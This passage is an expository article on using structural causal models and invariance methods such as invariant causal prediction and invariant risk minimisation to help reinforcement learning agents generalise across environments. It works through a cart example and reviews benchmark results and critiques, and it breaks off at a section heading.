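# Causal invariance and structural causal models as priors for generalisation in reinforcement learning

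## Environments, shifts and structural causal models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent that has learnt well in one setting often does badly in another that looks almost the same to a person. Some researchers try to fix this using the theory of causation. They model the world as a set of separate mechanisms, assume that a new setting changes only a few of them, and try to make the agent depend on those that stay the same.

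*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of this failure. An agent was trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, earning reward as its character advanced. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect the agent's choices, highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and background textures. Even an agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach a reward of about 5,000 in training. Timer readings correspond to particular places on a level the agent has played many times, but they correspond to different places on a new level, so what the agent has learnt about them helps little there.

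### Decision processes and families of them

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, the process is partially observable.

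In one example, an agent controls a cart on a straight rail. The state is the cart's position and velocity, the action is a push to the left or right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step that ends with the cart at a mark on the rail. A camera films the cart and the wall behind it, and the agent observes only the video. The friction of the rail and the colour of the wall differ from room to room.

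*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a collection of rooms as a contextual MDP, a decision process with an extra variable, the context, that stays constant during an episode (one run from a starting state) but may differ between episodes. The context can alter the rewards, transitions, starting states and observations, but not the set of actions. An environment is the MDP for one value of the context. In Procgen, a suite of games that generates its own levels, the context is the number that seeds a level, and the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range.

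Zero-shot generalisation is the expected return of a policy in test environments from which it has had no training data, whereas adaptation allows some further learning there. The boundary between them is blurry because Kirk and colleagues let a zero-shot policy remember earlier events in the same episode. For example, a cart agent that gives one trial push, sees how far the cart rolls and adjusts its next push still counts as zero-shot. Kirk and colleagues also define the generalisation gap as the return in training environments minus the return in test environments, but warn against using it alone because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

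Their survey also points out that no method can improve generalisation in every family of environments, because it is easy to construct families in which training gives the agent no information about the test. A method that helps in one family may do harm in another. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how the environments resemble each other, and the case for causal methods rests on this requirement.

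### The cart as a structural causal model

A structural causal model (SCM) states such resemblances in terms of causes. It consists of variables V₁, …, Vₙ, each with its own assignment

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Vᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise term that covers whatever the model leaves out. In the basic version the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that the world computes the left side from the right, and not the other way round. With mass and step length set to 1, the cart looks like this:

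- friction: k := a value that depends on the room
- wall colour: w := a value that depends on the room
- next velocity: v′ := v + a − k·v + noise
- next position: x′ := x + v′
- picture: o := image of a cart at x against a wall of colour w
- reward: r := 1 if x′ is at the mark, otherwise 0

Each line is a mechanism. The push a has an assignment as well, namely the policy. To draw the causal graph, put an arrow from every parent to its effect: from a, v and k to v′, from x and w to o, and so on. No arrow leads from w to v′, x′ or r, and those absences are the useful part of the drawing. (A process in which each state variable depends on only a few variables of the previous step, as here, is a factored MDP.)

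An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. Painting the wall red in every room is a hard intervention, written do(w = red). Sanding the rail is a soft intervention because friction still depends on the room, but through a changed assignment. The assignment for velocity stays the same, though it receives a different k. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing the policy is also a soft intervention, on the action.

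Observing a variable's value and setting it by intervention can give different probabilities for other variables. Suppose that an agent trains equally often in two rooms, one with a red wall and a rough rail, the other with a blue wall and a smooth rail. If w is the wall colour, then P(rough | w = red) = 1, since the red wall always occurs with the rough rail. But P(rough | do(w = red)) = 1/2, since painting the wall does not change the rail. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the general rule. Without intervention, the joint distribution is the product of the factors P(Vᵢ | PAᵢ), one for each variable Vᵢ given its parents PAᵢ. A hard intervention removes from this product the factors for the variables it sets.

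A statistical model is a single distribution, while a causal model is a set of distributions, one for each possible intervention. This makes a causal model harder to learn from data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the old example of storks and human births, whose numbers correlate across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and without further assumptions, no amount of passive data on the two numbers can decide between these graphs.

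Writing a decision process as an SCM assumes almost nothing about it. Deng and colleagues note that the translation is always possible, even for a partially observable process, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, hold that every standard RL setting implicitly encodes an SCM. The assumptions that could help an agent generalise are about which arrows are missing from the causal graph, or which assignments can change from one environment to the next.

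### Four kinds of shift

Kirk and colleagues classify differences between environments by the part of the decision process they affect, and the cart example includes a difference of each kind.

Repainting the wall is an observation shift because it changes the pictures but not how the cart moves. The best push at a given position and velocity stays the same, so an agent can ignore the paint without performing worse.

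Sanding the rail changes its friction k, which is a shift in dynamics. The agent can't handle this shift by ignoring variables, because the best push depends on k. It must either find out the friction or use a policy that performs acceptably at any friction. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies a problem of this type, in which the context alters physical quantities such as gravity and friction, the reward function stays fixed, and the agent observes neither the context nor the full state.

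Moving the mark on the rail is a reward shift. If the camera does not show the mark, no single policy can be best in both rooms, and someone has to tell the agent where the goal is. Finally, starting the cart at the far end of the rail is a shift of starting states. The mechanisms behind motion, the camera image and reward all stay the same, but the agent has little experience of that stretch. Knowing which mechanisms are stable does not make up for this unless the agent has also learnt them in a form that extends to positions it never visited.

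Benchmarks cover these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the observations, while 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. They explain that a new colour scheme or arrangement of objects is easier to program than an adjustable physics engine. A method's good average across such benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well it copes with a change in dynamics, such as different friction.

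### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues use an example about weather stations to argue that a change of environment should leave most assignments unchanged. Altitude affects temperature. The distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. If we factor the joint distribution in the causal direction, as P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude), only the first factor changes between the countries, whereas both factors generally change if we factor it as P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature).

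According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, separate mechanisms generate the data. Changing one leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be dependent. For example, push and velocity are strongly dependent even though the policy and the law of motion are separate mechanisms.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that small changes in distribution usually involve only a few of the causal factors. It has been presented as a consequence of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, but the connection seems looser. If mechanisms are independent, one can change without the others, but several may still change at once. A move from a laboratory to a factory could replace the rail, camera, paint and motor together without any of them influencing another. Sparsity also depends on the choice of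 variables, since one coat of paint changes thousands of mechanisms in a model whose variables are pixels.

The idea that a new environment replaces few mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged is an assumption about the world and cannot be derived from a theorem. Kaddour and colleagues concede that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the data at hand, and sometimes cannot be tested with any data. Researchers make this one anyway because the alternatives are poor. The usual assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution, is false whenever the environment shifts, and learning under unrestricted, adversarial shifts "seems infeasible", according to *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022).

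### The assumption as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability a learner assigns to each model before seeing any data. Machine learning has the broader notion of inductive bias, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains as the set of assumptions made about the desired function before observation. Causal assumptions can take either form, and they can be stronger or weaker.

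A strong causal prior rules models out. A designer who forbids any arrow from the wall to the cart's velocity gives every model with that arrow a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. If a dark wall heats up in the sun and warps the rail, the agent can never learn that the wall affects the cart's velocity. A milder prior disfavours models without excluding them. For example, the Mechanism Shift Score from *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* counts the conditional distributions that each candidate graph requires to change between pairs of environments. A graph with a low count agrees better with the hypothesis of sparse shifts.

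Whether a bias helps depends on the true causal graph, and the two training rooms show how one can mislead. Suppose that nobody has measured the friction. If paint has no effect on motion, the rooms differ in both wall colour and the law by which the cart slows down. If paint does affect motion, a single law can cover both rooms ("carts slow quickly in front of red walls and gently in front of blue ones"), and only the colour differs. Choosing the graph with the fewest changed mechanisms therefore selects the false one, in which an arrow runs from paint to motion. The designer who forbade that arrow gets this case right by using knowledge that the data did not contain.

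### Invariant and causal

An invariant relation need not be causal. A relation is invariant over a set of environments if the distribution of the target, given the chosen variables, is the same in all of them. The law about red and blue walls is invariant over the two training rooms, but it is not causal, and it fails in a third room with a red wall and a smooth rail.

In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) considers environments that may change the other variables in any way but leave the target's own assignment and noise distribution unchanged. The distribution of the target given its causal parents is then the same in every environment, because the function and the noise distribution determine it and neither has changed. This idea goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The reverse inference, from invariance to causes, generally needs either very many environments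 or special assumptions about the form of the functions or the noise. Tests for invariance can cover only the environments that have been observed.

Predicting a person's age from biological markers is an example from outside RL. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) discusses Horvath's epigenetic clock, whose training across many tissues favours markers with a fairly stable relation to age. The paper cautions against conflating robustness in unseen environments with causality in the interventional sense. The distinction is especially clear here because changing a person's tissues cannot change their date of birth.

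Being causal also doesn't guarantee that a relation will hold in the next environment. Bühlmann's result covers the full set of the target's causal parents, and only while the target's own assignment stays the same. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far in saying that a policy which relies solely on causal predictors is inherently robust to distribution shifts. Push and present velocity are causes of the cart's next velocity, but so is friction, and an agent that leaves friction out will predict the wrong velocity when sanding the rail changes the friction.

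### Confounders and nuisance variables

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them correlate even when neither affects the other, and distorts the apparent effect when one does. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two treatments. Let U be a patient's age, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 1 to patients with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.2, nobody on treatment 0 recovers in the clinic's records, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of the whole population and treatment 1 only 20%. Because age affects both the prescription and the recovery, a learner that relies on the recovery rates in the records picks the worse treatment.

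In the notation of da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the average reward in the records weights each value of the hidden cause u by P(u | s, a), while the expected reward from taking the action weights it by P(u | s). These weights are equal when the agent chooses its own actions without access to u, so confounding is mainly a danger when learning from someone else's decisions.

Wall colour is a nuisance variable rather than a confounder. A nuisance variable is a part of the observation that differs between environments and affects reward only through the agent's choice of action. An agent that watches the film may let the colour influence how it pushes the cart, but the colour is not part of the mechanisms that determine the cart's motion or the reward. Some RL papers use "confounder" for any noise specific to an environment, including wall colour. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*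 (2020), which studies processes in which each observation reveals one hidden state, uses the less misleading term "spurious variables" for environment-specific noise that does not affect the expected reward. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues separate confounding from such noise in their eleven test environments, with seven for confounding and four for spurious features and visual distraction.

The strict usage of "confounder" is worth keeping because hidden confounders and nuisance variables need different remedies. An agent can safely discard a nuisance variable from its description of the state, but a hidden confounder was never in that description and has already biased the data. The two training rooms involve both problems. The room confounds paint and friction in the strict sense because it is a common cause of both, while the paint is a nuisance variable that the agent mistakes for a guide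 to the rail.

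## Finding relations that hold in every environment

An agent can only be restricted to stable relations if somebody knows which ones are stable. Sometimes the designer knows. Otherwise the answer has to come from data, and the usual approach is to collect data in several environments and look for relations that do not change between them. Statisticians developed the main methods for supervised prediction, where a learner estimates a target Y from predictors X₁, …, Xₚ. RL researchers later adopted them to decide which parts of an observation an agent should keep. (This literature often calls an environment a "domain".)

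### A cause and an effect as predictors

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a regression small enough to work by hand. In the version below, N₁, N_Y and N₂ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1:

- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ := Y + N₂

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. For example, Y could be the velocity of a cart, X₁ the push that set it moving, and X₂ the reading of a velocity sensor.

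Y has variance 2, X₂ has variance 3, and their covariance is 2. The best linear prediction of Y from the sensor alone is therefore (2/3)X₂, with a mean squared error of 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. Predicting from the push alone gives an error of 1, because N_Y remains unexplained. The best linear prediction from both is ½X₁ + ½X₂, and its error is the variance of ½N_Y − ½N₂, which is 1/2.

Now suppose somebody mounts the sensor backwards at deployment, so that X₂ := −Y + N₂. The rule with both predictors then has error X₁ + (3/2)N_Y − ½N₂, whose variance is 1 + 9/4 + 1/4 = 3.5.

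| Predictors used | Rule learnt in training | Error in training | Error with the sensor reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor only | (2/3)X₂ | 2/3 | 6 |
| Both | ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 1/2 | 3.5 |

The three rules rank in a completely different order after the change. Always guessing zero would give an error of 2, so both rules that use the sensor are now worse than using no predictors.

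We cannot detect this from one environment's data, but we can by comparing data from two. Let the variances of X₁ and N_Y both be σ². The best coefficient on the sensor alone is then σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 2/3 when σ² = 1 and 8/9 when σ² = 4. With both predictors, the coefficient on the push falls from 1/2 to 1/5 and the coefficient on the sensor rises from 1/2 to 4/5. The coefficient on the push alone is 1 in both environments. Although the sensor works normally in both, its changing coefficient shows that the relation between reading and velocity depends on the environment.

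Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, makes no use of this warning because it minimises the average error over all the training data together. If we pool the two environments in equal parts, it gives the push a weight of 2/7 and the sensor 5/7, and the error with a reversed sensor rises to about 5.5 (with the variances back at 1). Minimising the error in the worst training environment doesn't help either. The noisier environment is always the worse one here, so this method chooses the best weights for that environment, 1/5 for the push and 4/5 for the sensor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst training error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors.

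### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison of environments into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It has three steps:

1. Choose an error level α, such as 5%.
2. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one, test at level α whether the distribution of Y given the variables in S is the same in every environment.
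3. Return the variables that belong to all the subsets that passed.

In the linear version, a subset passes if one set of regression coefficients fits every environment and the errors have the same distribution in each. The faster of the two tests Peters and colleagues propose fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of the errors in each environment with those in the others.

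The last step takes an intersection because a subset that includes a non-cause can also pass the test. Suppose the second environment changes only the variance of the push, from 1 to 4. Of the four subsets, the empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and the sensor alone fails because its coefficient changes from 2/3 to 5/6. The push alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments. The push and the sensor together also pass, with both coefficients and the error variance equal to 1/2 in each environment. This is the rule that does so badly with a reversed sensor, but it is invariant here because neither environment altered the sensor or the noise in Y. The intersection of the two accepted subsets contains only the push, which is the correct answer.

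If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the procedure returns is a direct cause of Y. This is because the set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When it is accepted, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only true causes, even if other tests give wrong results. The procedure therefore needs no multiple-testing correction, even when it tests many subsets.

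The procedure may find only some of the causes, or none. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes the test, so the intersection is empty and the procedure returns no causes. The same can happen with many environments if two predictors carry the same information. For example, if temperature is the only cause of Y and a data set records it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column passes by itself and the intersection of the two is empty. Peters and colleagues use an example from gene-knockout experiments to show that one accepted subset is not enough to determine the result. The activity of one gene varied more under interventions than without them, which rules out the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passes by itself. The procedure returns that gene if every accepted subset contains it, and returns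 nothing otherwise.

Adding environments can enlarge, but never shrink, the set of causes that the method could identify with unlimited data. The environments may change any predictor, by known or unknown interventions, but must not change the assignment of Y or the distribution of its noise. We can safely create environments by splitting one data set on a variable that Y does not influence, but splitting on an effect of Y can destroy the invariance of the true causes.

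Arjovsky and colleagues object that the requirement on the noise is too strict. In the first comparison above, where the variance of N_Y also rose to 4, the coefficient on the push stays at 1 but the error variance rises from 1 to 4. All four subsets then fail, so ICP cannot identify the push as a cause. They also object that the predictors must be meaningful causal variables, which pixels are not. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 20 predictors have more than a million.

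### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to deal with these problems. Their example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier learns to recognise the background and fails on a cow at the beach. The method has to construct its own variables from the image because no subset of the pixels is "the cow".

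IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a final rule w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all rules w̄, for every training environment e.

The optimisation has two levels. The inner level finds the best rule for the given features in each environment, and the constraint requires a single rule to be best in all of them. The outer level searches for the features with the lowest total error among those that satisfy the constraint. For squared error, the constraint means that any two environments have the same expected value of Y given the features, at every feature value that occurs in both. The noise in Y may still vary between environments, so IRM avoids the difficulty that ICP has with the cart.

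Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They fix the final rule as multiplication by w = 1, let Φ be the whole predictor, and minimise

Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · |∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)|² at w = 1 ).

The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the rule is not the best one there, and the objective penalises the predictor. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. This version is called IRMv1.

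We can solve the cart example with it. Take Φ = aX₁ + bX₂ and half the squared error as the loss. In the environment with variances σ², the gradient is

σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

For this to be zero at both σ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the bracket and b² must both be zero. So b = 0, which means two environments are enough to remove the sensor, and a is either 0 or 1. Only the push and the constant zero have zero penalty, and the push has the lower error.

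The result is different if the second environment changes only the variance of the push. The rule ½X₁ + ½X₂ is then invariant, as it was for ICP, and has the lower training error. IRM selects the most accurate invariant predictor, so it chooses this rule, which fails when the sensor is reversed. ICP gives the right answer in this case because it keeps only the variables common to all accepted subsets. The methods differ because ICP is designed to avoid naming false causes, whereas IRM is designed to predict well.

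Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digit images. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but is wrong in a quarter of cases. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on grey images scored 73.0% on the test environment, and no predictor that ignores colour can do better than 75% on average.

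### The gap between the penalty and the goal

The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces because its gradient compares the final rule only with rescaled versions of itself, rather than with every other rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difference can make IRMv1 worse than ordinary training.

Kamath and colleagues reduce Coloured MNIST to two input bits. The label Y is +1 or −1, X₁ (the digit) is Y with its sign flipped with probability 0.1, and X₂ (the colour) is Y with its sign flipped with probability β. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and the test environment has β = 0.9. The digit is the stronger signal in both training environments, so this should be an easy case. They calculated that, with unlimited data, half the squared error in the test environment is 0.18 for IRM with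 the full constraint, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the version that checks only rescaling, which is what IRMv1 becomes as λ grows. That last predictor depends on the colour more than the ordinary one does.

Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because the gradient for a fixed predictor is linear in β. If it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues find four antisymmetric predictors (those whose output changes sign when both inputs do) that pass the rescaling test in every such environment, but only two of them satisfy the full constraint. When the average β in training is below about 0.28, the method picks one of the other two because it has the lowest training error.

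The damage was smaller with real neural networks. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training on images coloured with these probabilities, and clearly better on the original Coloured MNIST. But Kamath and colleagues saw the predicted failure more distinctly when they gave the network the digit and the colour separately.

Limited data create another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the method finds the right predictor and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. No useful predictor was exactly invariant after the change, and strictly enforcing the rescaling condition left only the constant zero. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its value.

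### How many environments are needed

Even with the full constraint and unlimited data from each environment, there may be too few environments to identify the invariant relation. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features, both normally distributed given y. The invariant features have mean y·μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment, and the environmental features have mean y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The learner sees a function of all these features.

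If that function is linear, then, leaving aside degenerate cases, the best predictor that uses only invariant features is the solution of the IRM objective if and only if E > dₑ, where E is the number of training environments and dₑ is the number of environmental features. When E ≤ dₑ, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error.

For example, suppose that two background features, each with variance 1, have means 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each feature's relation to the label y changes, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so it appears invariant. A third environment, with means 2y and 3y, would show that it isn't, because the sum's mean would be 5y. In general, each new environment rules out one such combination of features, and there are as many to rule out as there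 are environmental features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of environmental features, dₑ, to be far larger than the number of environments, E, for complex data such as images. Arjovsky and colleagues had already found that their theorem required a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, but they called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Both can be right, because Coloured MNIST, which was one of those experiments, has essentially one environmental feature, the colour, and two environments.

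For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on inputs near the training data and uses them on all other inputs. It agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it agrees on almost all inputs with the predictor that ordinary training produces. If the environmental features relate to the label in the opposite way there, it is wrong nearly every time. The theorem shows that this predictor scores almost the same on the IRM objective as the best invariant predictor, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would find it.

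The problem can be easier if environments vary in a structured way. Kamath and colleagues consider inputs and labels that take finitely many values. They prove that if the probabilities of these values are an analytic function of the environment's parameters (a function whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere), then almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that is invariant under the full constraint. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. The number needed therefore depends on how the unseen environments relate to the training environments, which cannot be determined from the training data.

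### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods of this kind help on standard image data. Both researchers had also co-written the original IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms on seven data sets, each with several domains. It trains on all but one domain, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain in turn. Every algorithm gets the same networks and the same number of random settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

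Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of three ways of choosing the settings. IRM was slightly ahead of ordinary training on two of the photographic data sets, but the largest gap between them was on DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% against 41.2%. IRM is the only one of the nine algorithms that looks for an invariant relation between features and label in the sense of this section, so DomainBed is better evidence about domain generalisation as a field than about causal methods in particular.

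How one chooses the settings matters a great deal for IRM, as the results for Coloured MNIST show (averaged over its three domains):

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | Ordinary training, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
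| Hidden test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when the experimenter can look at the test domain. Someone who selects λ by accuracy in the training domains will choose a value that lets the network use colour, because colour helps there. Kamath and colleagues note that the original Coloured MNIST experiment also used the test environment to select IRM's settings. IRM's 66.9% accuracy in that experiment therefore shows that a good setting exists, but a user without data from the new environment may not be able to find it.

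Learning invariant relations may also have offered little advantage on these data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Coloured MNIST, a change of domain alters how the pictures look but probably not their labels, so a cartoon dog is still labelled a dog. If the relation between the whole image and its label is already stable, a sufficiently good classifier can learn it through ordinary training, and a large network with varied training images was a strong competitor. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted whether these were the right data sets and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

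### Causal predictors in tables of real data

It is unclear what the causal variables are in an image, whereas in a table about people one can at least argue about which columns cause the target. *Causal Regularization* (2019) described a growing belief among researchers that generalising across domains required causal models. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this belief directly.

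"Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?" (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the features that causally influence the target, and a wider set that also includes features that are only arguably causal. They then trained some models on the causal features and others on all available features, and compared the models' accuracy in the training domain and in a different one.

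The models with all features were more accurate in both domains on all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains either. This second result is stronger evidence against relying on causal features, since extra features are expected to help in the domain where the model was trained. Nastl and Hardt also report that recent causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data either failed to run or selected variables that were no better than the hand-picked ones.

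The cart example helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the sensor in the new domain gives X₂ := kY + N₂, where k was 1 in training. The rule with both predictors has a lower error than the rule that uses only the push when k is between about 0.38 and 2.62. The sensor could therefore lose 60% of its sensitivity, or more than double it, and still improve the prediction. Discarding an effect of the target reduces the error only when the shift is large, and the results suggest that shifts between the domains of these 16 tasks were mostly smaller.

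### Replies and the continuing dispute

Defenders of causal methods can answer that these experiments measure the wrong thing. Arjovsky and colleagues set out to minimise the largest error over all possible environments, including hypothetical ones, such as an intervention that sets X₂ to a million. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe the aim as improving worst-case performance, and leave average performance to ordinary training. If the sensor is reversed in a fraction q of new environments and normal in the rest, the rule with both predictors has an average error of 0.5 + 3q, against 1 for the push alone, so it is better on average if fewer than one environment in six has a reversed sensor. The push alone is still the better choice for somebody who must avoid even a single error of 3.5.

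This reply is correct, but it drops the claim that causal predictors usually generalise better and leaves the user to judge which extreme shifts are realistic. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) suggests one kind of case, in which the correlations among the predictors change. Its hypothetical example is a lung cancer risk model that is trained on an observational study and then used to make predictions in a clinical trial. An experimenter who assigns treatments breaks previously reliable correlations, and an RL agent can break correlations in its own data by changing its policy.

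*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) challenges how Nastl and Hardt selected features. It finds that several features they classed as causal have a relation to the target that changes between domains, while some non-causal features have a stable one. A model with all features can use the stable non-causal ones, so its advantage is to be expected. The paper argues that, because Nastl and Hardt did not test for stability before selecting features, their results show that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail in these data but do not test what happens when those assumptions hold.

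Nastl and Hardt checked that their findings hold when some variables are misclassified, but that check doesn't answer this objection. Even a correctly labelled cause can have an unstable relation to the target if the table leaves out another cause, and a table about employment or health is unlikely to contain every cause. However, the objection also weakens the position it defends. If well-informed people select causal features by hand and the relations still shift, then knowing what causes what is not enough, and one has to test for invariance as well.

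Such tests are limited by a shortage of environments. Each DomainBed data set has only a handful of domains, far fewer than Rosenfeld and colleagues require, which is one defence of IRM's results there. Most people who would want to use the method have similarly few. RL may be better placed, because a simulator can easily produce new environments, provided that its designer lets the right mechanisms vary. Having few samples from each environment adds to the difficulty, as Kamath and colleagues showed. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies this problem for domain adaptation, where the learner already has some data from the new domain.

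## State descriptions that carry over to new environments

ICP and IRM both look for relations that predict one target, such as a velocity or a label. An RL agent aims for a high return, the sum of rewards over many steps, and predicting the return requires more variables than predicting the next reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues) illustrates this with CartPole, a standard test where the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. An upright pole that is swinging fast earns the same reward as one at rest, but it is about to fall.

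The agent therefore has to keep the variables that determine the reward, the variables that determine those variables' next values, and so on.

### Block MDPs

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that receive rich observations, such as images, generated from a small number of hidden states. In its model, the block MDP, the hidden state s and the action a determine the distribution of the next state, p(s′ | s, a). The agent never sees s, only an observation x drawn from an emission distribution q(x | s). The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state.

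*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent can plan in an ordinary MDP with one state per block once it has learnt a decoder, a function from observations to hidden states. Under certain identifiability assumptions, Du and colleagues' method needs an amount of data that is polynomial in the number of hidden states and does not depend explicitly on the size of the observation space.

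Zhang and colleagues extended the model to a family of environments that share hidden states, transitions and rewards, but each environment e has its own emission function qₑ. An observation that occurs in two environments must come from the same state in both. The films of the cart fit this model if each observation consists of two successive frames, because a single frame shows the cart's position but not its velocity. Repainting the wall gives another environment in the family, but sanding the rail or moving the mark does not, because sanding changes the transitions and moving the mark changes the reward.

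A decoder that worked in every environment would solve the problem, because a policy that is optimal for the decoded states in training would be optimal everywhere. But *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that generalisation can be impossible unless the emission functions have something in common. If a new camera scrambled the pixels in an unknown way, the agent could not recognise anything, even though the physics would be unchanged. In their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the state while the rest are noise that depends on the environment. The agent has to find out which variables to keep.

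### States that behave alike

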